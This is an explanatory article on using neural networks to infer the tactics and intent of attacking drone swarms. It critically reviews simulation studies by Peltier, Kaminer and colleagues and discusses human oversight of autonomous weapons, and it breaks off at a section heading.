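# Machine-learning inference of adversary intent in military engagements: the case for and against

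## What it means to infer an adversary's intent

Inferring an adversary's intent means estimating what an opponent is trying to achieve from what a defender can observe, such as where the opponent moves, how fast, alongside whom and in what circumstances. Officers and intelligence analysts have long done this by judgement. Researchers now train neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to do part of it for drones and aircraft. They hope this will help defenders choose better counter-manoeuvres, which are movements or deployments in response to what the opponent seems to be doing.

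Suppose ten drones are approaching a ship screened by a few unmanned craft, and the crew has seconds to respond. If the drones can't communicate, each may head for the nearest target, so several will choose the same one, and a single decoy in front might draw off half of them. If they do communicate and have divided up the targets, the same decoy will draw off only one. The crew wants to know which case it faces, but has only the drones' positions and velocities to go on.

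The scene is invented, but researchers have simulated its parts. *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2024), from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, describes neural networks trained to identify the attackers' tactic in simulated engagements between ten attackers and ten unarmed defenders. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) plans the movements of defenders protecting one valuable asset from a swarm, a group of autonomous vehicles that attack or manoeuvre together.

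### What a track can and cannot show

People who talk about "reading" the ten drones often conflate four questions: what the object is (a small drone, a bird or an airliner), what it can do, which tactic it follows, and what its controller intends. A tactic here is the rule by which a drone moves and picks targets.

Movement data are more useful for some of these questions than for others. They mostly rule out identities (an object that hovers is not an airliner), and a defender who wants a positive identification needs a camera image, a transponder signal or similar evidence. They also set a minimum for capability. A drone that has just flown at 40 metres a second can do at least that, but its track shows nothing about its warhead. Movement data are most useful for inferring tactics, because different rules of movement produce different tracks, provided the drones have had time and occasion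 to behave differently. The track shows only the part of the intent that the drone has already acted out.

In *An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework*, Kaza, Mehta and colleagues (2024) model a drone's intent as an ordered series of regions it passes through near a protected area, together with a way of moving. Their surveillance drone passes through three regions along the edge of the area. One version of their direct attack passes through the same three regions in the same order before going in, and a harmless drone may wander between two of them. Speed and turning may still tell these drones apart, but a defender who relies on the route alone cannot distinguish the attack from surveillance until the attacking drone heads into the area.

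Intent is hard to infer partly because it has several components. *Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models* (Brown, Santos and Bell, 2002) uses a military definition with four: the end-state a commander wants, his reason for wanting it, his means, and how committed he is to it. Radar gives fairly direct evidence only of the means.

Researchers reduce intent to a short list of labels that a machine can output, and Kaza and colleagues show how much these lists differ. Some studies predict whether a drone will enter, leave or stay in an area. Others choose between smuggling, surveillance and a kamikaze attack, and one sorts ground vehicles into column, wedge and pincer formations. But a pincer is a tactic and entering an area is a destination, so a defender who knows either still doesn't know what the adversary wants there. A paper that reports inferring "intent"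 may therefore have inferred something much narrower, which readers can check by looking at its labels. Researchers have a practical reason to use finer lists, because mistaking an attack for surveillance does far more harm than confusing two harmless flights.

### From sensor track to manoeuvre

The process starts with a sensor, often a radar. Software detects objects in the signal and joins successive detections into tracks, usually with some variant of the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of an object's position with a new, noisy measurement of it. This gives a running estimate of the object's position, velocity and perhaps turn rate. A stretch of these estimates, called the observation window, goes to a classifier, a trained model that assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, usually with a probability for each. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural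 Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (2025), for example, the classifier outputs a probability for each of four attacking tactics. A person or another program then uses the probabilities to choose a manoeuvre.

Studies of each link assume that the one before it has worked. Kaza and colleagues assume that detection and tracking have succeeded. Peltier and colleagues assume that the defender knows every attacker's full trajectory and can still tell two attackers apart when their paths cross. If a real tracker swapped two drones as they crossed, the classifier would receive two tracks that each combined part of one drone's path with part of the other's.

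The last link can also fail when the label is right. Walton and colleagues found an example when they had a program search for defender movements that would give the protected asset the best chance of survival. In the simplest version of their model, each defender's probability of being alive fell, but the defender kept repelling attackers at full strength. The program therefore found plans in which defenders that were almost certainly destroyed kept herding the swarm away, which the researchers call "ghost herding", and the model substantially overrated the defence. Knowing the attackers' tactic would not have fixed this, but tying each defender's influence to its chance of survival did.

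A defence may sometimes manage without an accurate model of how the attackers steer. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a chain from sensing through threat ranking to the assignment of defenders. In one displayed run, the defenders intercepted all ten attackers before any reached the protected zone, although the attackers flew fixed patterns instead of the time-optimal paths that the design assumed. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the value of a tactic label depends on what the rest of the defence would have done without it.

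### How a classifier learns, and why it cannot answer "none of these"

Training is "supervised", meaning that the researchers give the network many example tracks with their correct labels. The network starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces a guess for each example, and a formula scores how bad the guess was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which makes the penalty about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. The training program repeatedly adjusts the settings slightly to lower the penalty. Finally, the researchers test the network on examples that they kept out of training.

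Researchers already know the correct label for a tactic in a simulation because they programmed the attackers. To label a real opponent's intent, somebody has to find out afterwards what it was or guess, and the network will learn any guesses along with the rest of the training data.

The restriction to known classes comes from the arithmetic at the end. A typical network produces one raw score per class and turns the scores into probabilities by a formula called softmax:

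p(class *i*) = exp(score *i*) / sum of exp(score *j*) over all classes *j*

With four tactics and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities come out at roughly 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Scores of −8, −9, −10 and −10 give exactly the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The four numbers always add up to one. So a swarm that follows a fifth tactic will still get one of the four names, possibly with a high probability attached. Designers can add an "unknown" class, but that class needs training examples too. They can also have the system withhold an answer when no probability is high, which helps only if unfamiliar swarms actually produce low probabilities. (Whether a stated 61% deserves to be taken as 61% is the separate matter of calibration.)

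### Where a person comes in

A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise the system as it acts and keep a veto, or set the rules beforehand (such as the area, the hours and the kinds of target) and leave the rest to the machine.

The US Department of Defense defines these arrangements for weapons in the glossary of DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets the operator stop an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with "human in the loop" and the supervised one with "human on the loop".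 These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The arrangements differ in what the person knows at the moment of action. Someone who approves a strike has a particular target in view. A supervisor has to notice an error in time, which in the ship's case means within seconds. Someone who only set the rules may know very little. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out in the ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems (2021) that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

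A decision support system, by contrast, gives estimates or recommendations to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue that the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker than it sounds if the person has four seconds to decide and no other source of information.

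Whether a swarm classifier is decision support, part of an autonomous weapon, or neither depends on how its output is used. Suppose it gives an 85% probability that ten drones are coordinating. If the officer of the watch sees that figure on a screen, the classifier is decision support. If the figure goes straight to a program that picks targets and fires, the classifier is a component of an autonomous weapon. If it goes to the steering system of an unarmed decoy, the system falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even with no human involved, because the decoy engages no targets.

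Some existing systems can either act on their own or leave the decision to an operator. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, leave the final decision to an operator. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* makes the same point about software in general. A claim about how safe a classifier is therefore means little without specifying what its output is connected to.

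### Earlier work on reasoning about opponents

Intent inference predates the present networks. Brown and colleagues trace it to work by Geddes in 1986 and describe it as deducing a person's goals from their observed actions. Artificial intelligence researchers call the related task of working out the plan behind a series of actions "plan recognition". In the system that Brown and colleagues proposed, military planners would first list an adversary's possible objectives and actions, and the software would search among those. Early work therefore already used a fixed list of classes, but experts wrote it by hand.

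*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) places intent inference within the wider field of adversarial reasoning, which it defines as computational ways of inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions. It divides the field into three themes: recognising the opponent's intent and plan, discovering deception, and formulating a strategy that allows for the opponent's countermoves. Discovering deception is necessary because a capable opponent will probably conceal his plans and plant deceptions.

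Kott and Ownby's main example is CADET, a planning tool for US Army ground operations. Nine officers graded battle plans without knowing whether the tool or human staff had produced them. The tool's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human ones 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours with the tool and 16 without it. The judges never felt that the tool neglected the enemy, yet Kott and Ownby concede that its apparent foresight was "largely an illusion". It applied stock rules for reactions and counteractions to an outline that a human had drawn up, and it did not deal with deception. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started RAID, a programme to predict enemy actions and detect deceptions during the fighting.

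### The two positions

The first argument for machine inference is speed. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a simulated five-against-five drone fight that ended in 5.3 seconds, and a Chinese truck-mounted system that can launch up to 48 drones, or up to 200 from several trucks together. No officer can follow 200 tracks and judge how they relate to one another. A network can give an early answer, and Peltier and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate answer now may be worth more than a better one later. A defender who knows the tactic should then waste fewer interceptors and lose fewer craft. That benefit is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. It measured how often the networks named the tactic, and its simulated defenders were unarmed and moved at random. There is also a humanitarian argument. In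 a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepted that decision support systems may help reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly.

Critics answer that the data do not contain the adversary's purpose, which is what a defender most needs to know. Two controllers with opposite purposes can fly the same route, and an opponent who learns which movements the classifier associates with which label can fly the misleading ones; Kott and Ownby already listed this as a problem for pattern recognition. Mistakes can kill, either because the defender fires on someone harmless or because he holds fire against an attacker. Advocates also sometimes overextend the argument from speed, which is a good reason to estimate a swarm's tactic quickly but a much poorer one for letting a machine fire on an estimate of intent. Real swarms do not yet match the simulated ones, either. Justin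 Bradley, an aerospace engineer, told The Wall Street Journal that drones still perceive one another too poorly and depend on radio links that jamming easily disrupts. The US military is nonetheless planning for faster warfare. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, in targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 the military expects AI to initiate actions while humans monitor, and accepts that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The same doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

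## A neural network that classifies the tactics of a drone swarm

Peltier and colleagues trained their networks to determine whether the drones in an attacking swarm divide the targets among themselves, and whether each drone aims at where its target will be instead of where the target is now. Neither question concerns what the swarm's controller wants, so the networks infer tactics but not intent. Peltier and colleagues published the final version of the study in *IEEE Transactions on Aerospace and Electronic Systems* in February 2025. They say it was the first to apply such networks to swarms.

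Both questions come from flying exercises. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, in which teams from the US military academies each flew up to 25 drones with simulated weapons. The organisers supplied several control algorithms, which either sent each drone after the closest enemy or allocated targets across the whole swarm, and either chased a target or flew to intercept it. Allocation and interception both improved performance, so a defender has some reason to care whether an attacking swarm uses them.

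### Two attributes and four tactics

The researchers call the first attribute communication. Attackers without it each go for the nearest defender, while those with it divide up the defenders in a kind of auction. The program takes the defenders one at a time and gives each the closest free attacker, and any attackers left over go for the nearest defender. With ten on each side, this gives every defender exactly one pursuer at the start. The program repeats the targeting at every time step, so an attacker can change target mid-flight.

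The label "communication" is loose, because the simulation varies only whether the attackers divide up the targets, which Peltier and colleagues link to having a radio. Drones that received separate targets before launch could look much like a communicating swarm while keeping radio silence, and drones that used their radios to mass on a single target would look like a swarm that was not communicating. A defender who jammed the attackers' frequencies because a network had classified them as communicating might achieve nothing.

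The other attribute is proportional navigation. Strictly, this is a guidance rule under which a missile turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, but the study uses an approximation. At each step, the program calculates where the attacker and target would meet if the target kept its current velocity and the attacker flew at top speed, and the attacker aims for that point. An attacker without the attribute aims at the target's current position, so it usually ends up chasing a moving target from behind.

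The two attributes combine into four tactics:

| Tactic | Targets shared out? | Aim point |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | Target's current position |
| Greedy+ | No | Predicted intercept point |
| Auction | Yes | Target's current position |
| Auction+ | Yes | Predicted intercept point |

Suppose a defender is due north of an attacker and flying east at 30% of the attacker's speed. A Greedy attacker sets off due north and curves east as it follows, while a Greedy+ attacker sets off about 17 degrees east of north and flies nearly straight.

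### The simulated engagement

The engagements take place in two dimensions. Ten defenders start near the origin, and ten attackers start at rest around a point 40 distance units to the east and 40 to the north. Each defender flies in a straight line at a random constant speed, between 5% and 40% of the attackers' top speed, and in a random direction between north and east. The researchers kept the defenders slow to avoid endless chases. The defenders are unarmed and are there to make the attackers manoeuvre. An attacker eliminates a defender by coming within one unit of it.

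One equation moves each attacker:

m · r̈ = K · (a − r) / |a − r| − B · ṙ

Here r is the attacker's position, ṙ its velocity, r̈ its acceleration and a its aim point. The left side is mass times acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The term with K is thrust towards the aim point. Dividing (a − r) by its own length leaves only a direction, so the attacker pushes just as hard from 50 units away as from five. The term with B is drag, which grows with speed and caps it. Thrust and drag balance at a speed of K/B, which the researchers set to 1, and the ratio m/B, which they set to 10 time steps, governs how quickly an attacker gets there. (The 2024 paper prints the difference as r − a, which would drive the attackers away from their targets. Clark and colleagues give the same term in the order used here, so the earlier version is presumably a misprint.)

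The tactic affects this equation only through the aim point. Attackers neither attract nor repel one another, and nothing else distinguishes a Greedy swarm from an Auction+ swarm. The four tactics therefore differ only when the attackers have several moving targets, which matters for any real defence. If all ten attackers ignored the defenders and flew at one fixed building, there would be no targets to share out and the intercept point would be the building itself. All four tactics would then produce identical movement, and no classifier could tell them apart.

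For straight flight, the equation gives a speed of 1 − e^(−t/10) after t steps, or about 63% of the maximum after 10 steps and 86% after 20. After 20 steps, an attacker has covered about 11 of the roughly 57 units that separated the swarms. A network with a 20-step observation window must therefore classify the tactic while the attackers are still accelerating and have most of the distance left to cover, which is when a defender would want the classification.

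### What the networks received and how well they did

Peltier and colleagues simulated 4,800 engagements, 1,200 for each tactic. They used 2,880 for training and 720 for choosing settings, and kept 1,200 for the final test. The engagements lasted 133 steps on average, but the researchers cut all of them to 58, the length of the shortest. They compared windows of 20 and 58 steps, about 15% and 44% of an average engagement. They concentrated on the opening partly because a defender wants a quick answer. They also expected the tactics to look alike towards the end, since Auction attackers double up on the remaining defenders.

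At each step, the input is four numbers per attacker, two for position and two for velocity. It includes nothing about the defenders.

The researchers tried five network designs. One was a plain fully connected network, and two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the time series. The others were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through the steps in order and carries information forward, and a transformer, which weighs all the steps against one another. The LSTM and the transformer also had versions that give an answer at every step, which makes seven architectures. The researchers trained each architecture with each of the two windows and each of three kinds of output (the tactic, the two attributes, or all of these together), for 42 configurations. In the networks with combined output, the attribute estimates fed into the tactic estimate. Combining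 the outputs improved results in 11 of 14 cases.

All the networks except the step-by-step LSTM scored between 90% and 97%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result with only 20 steps was 97%. The longer window raised accuracy in nine configurations, by less than four percentage points. The smallest convolutional networks took up about 0.1 megabytes and the transformers about 50, so a small drone could probably carry one of the accurate classifiers.

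For comparison, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 84% accuracy. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into probabilities, reached only 32%, probably because a weighted sum of separate velocities cannot express how the attackers' headings relate to one another. These relations, such as whether the headings converge or fan out, show whether the attackers are sharing out targets. The random forest can express them at least partly, so it is the more informative baseline. Neural networks cut its 16% error rate to between 3% and 10%, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than the comparison with logistic regression suggests.

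An accuracy of 97% on 1,200 test engagements means about 36 mistakes, and chance alone could move the figure by about a percentage point either way. It is also the best result of many attempts, and the researchers chose the 20-step window after performance spiked at that length in preliminary runs. The ranking among the leading networks therefore means little. These problems are too small to undermine the main finding that, in this simulation, a swarm's first movements are enough to identify its tactic nearly every time.

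The networks' accuracy was measured on data in which the four tactics were equally common. The researchers balanced the data deliberately, which makes accuracy a fair measure because a network gains nothing by favouring one answer. Real opponents will prefer some tactics to others. If most of them flew Greedy+, the hardest tactic to recognise under noise, overall accuracy would be lower than in the balanced test, even with the same networks.

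### Why velocity carries the information

When the researchers removed the attackers' positions from the input, accuracy did not fall and training became smoother. They also report that position had almost no weight in the logistic regression, but that model was right only 32% of the time, so its weights are much weaker evidence that position matters little than the removal experiment. In a further analysis, they found that the networks relied most on the moments when the attackers' acceleration changed.

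This follows from the equation of motion. The tactic determines the aim point, which sets the direction of thrust, so a change of target or way of aiming directly affects the velocity. Position is the velocity added up over time, plus a random starting point unrelated to the tactic. If a network already has the velocities, the positions mostly add information about where the attackers started.

Position might matter more if the network also received the defenders' positions. It could then infer which defender each attacker was heading for and whether two attackers had chosen the same one. Peltier and colleagues left out defender data and separation distances to keep a first study simple, so they showed only that an attacker's position adds no useful information beyond its velocity when the input omits its possible targets. A defender presumably knows where his own craft are and could include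 their positions in the input.

Because the network relies on velocity and the attackers came from the north-east in every training engagement, it may have learned to associate particular headings, such as 230 degrees, with particular tactics. Those associations would no longer hold if a swarm arrived from the west. This would be distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Engineers could rotate every track to a common direction before classifying it. The researchers list other orientations and starting positions as future work, but their 2025 follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, still does not include them.

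### Larger swarms

The researchers repeated the exercise with 25, 50, 75 and 100 drones on each side. Accuracy stayed about level or improved, and they conclude that developers can tune a network on small swarms and expect it to work on large ones.

This result supports the method, but it doesn't mean that one trained network can handle a swarm of any size. The researchers generated new engagements for each size, and each extra attacker adds four numbers per step to the input. They describe swarms smaller than those in the training data as an unsolved problem. An operator with a network trained for 100 attackers would need another technique to handle 63, such as filling the unused inputs with dummy values.

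The improvement is also partly due to the assumption that all attackers use the same tactic. Each drone then provides another noisy example of that tactic, so larger swarms should be easier to classify. If the swarm mixed several tactics, adding drones could just as well make classification harder.

### What the noise result shows

To imitate imperfect sensors, Peltier and colleagues added random errors to every measurement. They expressed the size of the errors as a percentage of a typical value, which was 40 units for position and 1 for velocity. At the 50% level, the standard deviation is therefore 20 units in each position coordinate and half the attackers' top speed in each velocity component. They report about 80% accuracy at this level and describe the decline as graceful. The exception was the fully connected network, which deteriorated so quickly that they consider it unrealistic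 for practical use.

The 80% is high for errors this large, but it is plausible because the simulated errors are independent from one step to the next and largely cancel when averaged. An error of 0.5 would throw off a single reading of a fast attacker's heading by roughly 27 degrees. Averaged over 58 steps, it shrinks to about 0.07, or roughly four degrees, and there are ten attackers to average over. Real sensor errors are often not independent. A misaligned radar is wrong in the same direction every time, and a tracking filter tends to lag throughout a turn. Averaging doesn't remove these errors, and the study did not simulate them.

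With noise added, the networks could still tell fairly well whether attackers were sharing out targets, but they lost much of their ability to tell pursuit from interception. This is unsurprising, because the defenders are slow and fly broadly towards the attackers, so an intercepting attacker barely has to aim ahead of its target. By a rough calculation from the study's settings, the initial headings for pursuit and interception differ by at most 16 degrees, and typically by closer to five. Peltier and colleagues add that the difference shrinks further as an attacker closes in. The two tactics would presumably be easier to separate if the targets were faster and crossed the attackers' path.

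To compare attributes with tactics fairly, the researchers corrected for guessing:

normalised error = 1 − (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 80% gives an error of about 27% on four tactics, where chance is 25%, and 40% on a yes-or-no attribute, where chance is 50%. By this measure, the error for the tactic as a whole closely followed the error for navigation, because a network that misclassifies one attribute gets the tactic wrong however confident its prediction of the other.

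The largest qualification appeared only in a later paper, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, which reports that the noise curve came from 51 networks, each trained at its own noise level. The curve therefore shows what a defender could achieve if he knew the noise level in advance and had a matching network ready, but jamming can change that level within one engagement. A reader of the 2024 paper could easily take the curve to show how a single network performs as noise increases.

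The follow-up also tested networks at noise levels other than the one they were trained on. Networks trained on heavy noise made more mistakes on clean data and fewer on noisy data. A defender with only one network would therefore have to choose between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on noisy data, unless training on mixed conditions reduces the problem. The same researchers went on to try such training.

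### One fixed tactic and complete tracks

In every simulated engagement, all the attackers use the same tactic throughout. Peltier and colleagues say they chose this simple setup to show that the idea could work. They also point out that each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of tactics, so two attributes give four tactics and ten would give 1,024.

If a swarm flies Greedy for 20 steps and then switches to Auction, a network that classified it correctly at step 20 could leave the defender with the wrong answer at step 30. The researchers propose either using the architectures that give an answer at every step, so that a change of tactic appears as a change in the output, or running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on very short windows. For swarms that mix tactics, they suggest Group Activity Recognition, which might pick out the subgroups. Other researchers have applied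 this family of methods to the movements of basketball players.

The step-by-step transformer was among the five best performers, so part of what the proposal requires already exists. However, it has not yet been tested on a swarm that changes tactics mid-engagement. Every training engagement used a single tactic, and the researchers gave each of its steps the same label, which may even have taught the network to keep its early answer. The proposal is sensible, but it will need engagements in which the tactic changes. An opponent who changes tactics to mislead the network will be even harder to classify.

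The networks also have no class for an unfamiliar tactic. Every swarm in the test data followed one of the four known tactics, so the 97% figure does not measure how often a real attack would use a different one.

The assumption of complete tracks is just as convenient. Every attacker keeps a fixed place in the input, so attacker three always supplies the same four of the 40 numbers. If a tracker lost that drone for five steps, the input would contain a kind of gap that never occurred in training. Attackers ordinarily disappear in combat as they are shot down, but none do in the simulation because the defenders are unarmed. In a working defence, the better the interceptors shot, the more gaps the classifier would have to handle. The researchers list missing data, shuffled tracks and sensors of limited range among the problems for future work.

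They would have preferred real data, and they obtained and cleaned the records of the Service Academies Swarm Challenge. But they found only about ten engagements, complicated by vehicle failures and communication problems, and decided that these had little value for the study. Ten engagements are too few for training, but they might have served as a rough test of whether a network trained in simulation classifies real tracks sensibly, if someone recorded which algorithm each team was flying.

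Instead of running such a test, Peltier and colleagues argue that Newtonian simulation approximates real movement accurately at this scale. That is plausible for a single drone, but less reassuring for a swarm with dropped messages, gusts of wind and a few failing motors, where the departures from the model may be as large as the differences between tactics. Clark and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers and use a more general form of the equation, are more cautious. They write that their models may or may not approximate real drone engagements well, and that checking them against hardware is a separate question.

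### Whether knowing the tactic helps the defence

The study did not measure whether classifying tactics helps the defence, and its simulated defenders could not have used a label. The simulation records which defenders survive, but only to remove the others from play. A benefit is still fairly plausible, since a decoy, for instance, should work better against a Greedy swarm than against an Auction swarm. But a label helps only if the best response differs between tactics, the defender still has time to carry it out, and wrong labels do less harm than correct ones do good.

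Related work by the same group has not filled the gap. The 2025 follow-up chooses the defenders' movements to make classification more accurate, rather than to improve survival. Walton and colleagues optimise the survival of a protected asset and remark that defenders may need to infer how a swarm coordinates before choosing a counter-strategy, but they take the attackers' behaviour as given.

It would not be hard to test directly how much knowing the tactic helps the defenders. Researchers could give the defenders weapons and a choice of manoeuvres, then run the same attacks three times, once telling them the true tactic, once giving them the network's estimate, and once telling them nothing. Comparing the first and third runs would show how much the defenders gain from knowing the tactic, and the second would show how much of that gain remains when the network makes errors.

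Some researchers don't classify the swarm's tactics. Sharif (2024), in *Deep Learning Methods for Decentralized Decision-Making in Counterswarm Engagements*, a thesis from the same school, trained a network to choose a defender's heading directly. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, does measure whether the defence succeeds. His defenders plan as though the intruders will respond to them in the best way available, and replan when the intruders move differently. Against intruders capable of evasive manoeuvres, the estimated chance of intercepting all of them was 96.8%, compared with 94.6% for a method that plans only the defenders' moves.

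Allen's conditions favour the defence. His interceptors are faster than the intruders, whereas the defenders in Peltier and colleagues' study are far slower than their attackers. Both defences have complete information about where everyone is. Allen's intruders also make evasive movements without regard to the interceptors' positions. Still, his figures give an idea of the performance a tactic classifier has to improve on. In his scenario, a defence that already plans this way fails 3.2% of the time, so even a perfect tactic label could raise its success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points.

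## Moving the defenders so that the swarm reveals its tactic

A real attack will differ from the simulations used to train a network. The defender may have three drones instead of ten, or may have to keep them out of restricted airspace. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and their co-authors tried to address this by training networks on more varied engagements and having a program choose the defenders' paths so that the attackers' responses would be as easy as possible to tell apart. The attackers still use one of the same four tactics throughout, and the defenders are still unarmed.

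### Training on varied conditions

The researchers varied the number of defenders (from 1 to 15, always against 10 attackers), how the defenders moved, and the noise level (from 0 to 50).

The defenders moved in one of five ways. In "Star", the motion from the original study, each defender takes a random heading between north and east. "Semi" widens that range from 90 to 180 degrees. In "Straight", all the defenders fly north-east, directly at the attackers. In the two perpendicular motions, they all fly across the line between the swarms, north-west in one and south-east in the other.

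Covering every combination would have taken 15 × 5 × 51 = 3,825 sets of engagements, so the researchers varied one condition at a time and kept the others at their original values. The engagements for the network trained on all five motions therefore always had ten defenders and no noise. The results don't show how the network would perform with three defenders flying sideways while the enemy jams the radar. In a later experiment, the researchers combined the five motions with one to ten defenders, again without noise.

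A network trained on a single defender motion did well on that motion and on similar ones, such as Star and Semi, but struggled with dissimilar ones. The defender causes this distribution shift, because flying his drones in a new way changes how the attackers move and therefore changes the network's input. The network trained on all five motions exceeded 90% accuracy on every motion except Straight.

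Almost every network did worst with the Straight motion, in which the defender's drones fly directly at the swarm. The researchers attribute this to the attackers hardly needing to manoeuvre, and the geometry supports that explanation. If a target flies directly at an attacker, the point where they will meet lies in the same direction as the target's current position, so pursuit and interception produce the same heading and are hard to tell apart.

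Training on varied force sizes also helped when there were few defenders. With two to five defenders, the network trained on all 15 force sizes reached 75–94% accuracy. Accuracy could not be nearly as high with a single defender, because Greedy and Auction attackers behave identically when there is only one target to assign. Even identifying the navigation attribute perfectly would then give only about 50% accuracy. Accuracy stopped rising once the defenders outnumbered the attackers, since each attacker can pursue only one target at a time.

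Training one network on many noise levels together improved accuracy at most of the levels tested. This reduces the need to choose between a network suited to clean data and one suited to noisy data.

These results are useful, but the researchers tested each combined network only on the kinds of condition it had trained on. Exceeding 90% on four motions shows that one network can learn several motions, but not that it could handle a motion absent from its training. Leaving one motion out of training and then testing on it would have helped to check this. The combined networks also had more data, with 14,400 training engagements for the five-motion network and 2,880 for each single-motion network. Variety is more likely than extra data to explain the improvement on dissimilar motions, because more examples of Star would teach a network little about the perpendicular motions. But the extra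 data may explain why a combined network sometimes beat a network trained only on the condition being tested.

### Scoring a set of defender paths

The network's input is the attackers' positions and velocities, which the defender can influence but not choose. If his ten drones stay bunched together, attackers that divide up the targets will fly in much the same direction as attackers that all go for the nearest one. If the drones spread out, the attackers that divide up the targets will spread out too.

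To score a set of defender paths, the program simulates the attackers' response four times, once for each tactic, and gives each response to the network. The four outputs form a 4×4 matrix, with a row for the tactic the attackers actually used and a column for each tactic the network could name. In this example the first row comes from the study and the other three are invented (all figures are percentages):

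| Tactic used | Greedy | Greedy+ | Auction | Auction+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | **94** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Greedy+ | 5 | **88** | 2 | 5 |
| Auction | 2 | 1 | **95** | 2 |
| Auction+ | 1 | 6 | 4 | **89** |

The diagonal holds the probabilities that the network gave to the correct tactic. Adding up the diagonal gives what mathematicians call the trace of the matrix, and the researchers call this total the sum of true predictions:

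94 + 88 + 95 + 89 = 366

The maximum is 400. A network that gave every tactic 25% regardless of its input would score 100.

The program then adjusts the paths and rescores them to find the highest total. With ten defenders and a 20-step observation window, a plan consists of 400 coordinates. The defenders must start from their current positions, stay inside a permitted area, and keep their speed between a minimum and a maximum. A cap on acceleration rules out impossibly sharp turns, and any two defenders must stay a minimum distance apart to avoid colliding.

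The researchers suggest that a planner could require a score of at least 390. Three of the diagonal entries can add up to at most 300, so this score guarantees at least 90% for every tactic. The rule is cautious, since the score of the matrix above guarantees only 66%, although its lowest diagonal entry is 88%. The threshold would have to rise with the number of tactics, to 490 out of 500 for five.

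The 90% figure, which the researchers call a minimum prediction accuracy, is the probability the network outputs in one simulated engagement. It doesn't measure how often the network would be right if the attackers started from slightly different places or the radar readings of their positions were inaccurate. Flying the chosen paths against a few hundred varied attacks would measure that.

### How much the chosen paths helped

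The best score was 399 out of 400, which means at least 99% for every tactic. The search reached it in one engagement, from two different starting motions, using a network trained on 120,000 engagements. With a network trained on 14,400 engagements, the score was lower from every starting motion.

In another engagement, Star had the highest score before optimisation, and the program raised it by 22%. But the search that started from Semi ended with a higher score, so a defender can't rely on improving only the motion that scores highest at first. The researchers conclude that the defender should optimise from every starting motion, but they overstate the benefit when they say this guarantees finding the best paths. The search improves a plan in small steps and can get stuck, so running it from all five motions guarantees only the best of those five results.

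To estimate how many defenders a planner needs, they ran 50 optimisations of a single engagement, one for each combination of the five starting motions and one to ten defenders. Star and Semi gave the best results with up to five defenders, but the perpendicular motions kept improving with more defenders and eventually overtook them. A planner could use these results to find the smallest force that reaches 390, but that force size would apply only to one arrangement of attackers.

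The optimised results all come from a handful of engagements, with networks trained on data without noise. They show that the method can work, but a best score of 399 is much weaker evidence of typical performance than the accuracy figures for varied training, which come from thousands of test engagements. The room for improvement may also be small, because with ten defenders flying Star, the network trained on all five motions was right more than 90% of the time without optimisation. Choosing paths should matter most when there are few defenders or they have little room to move.

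The program may find defender paths that really separate the four tactics, or paths that happen to suit the quirks of one network. The researchers propose testing the optimised paths on other networks, which would help to show which it has found. In the case they illustrate, the attackers' tracks became smoother and crossed less often, a mild sign that the tactics really had become easier to distinguish.

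### What the program has to know about the attackers

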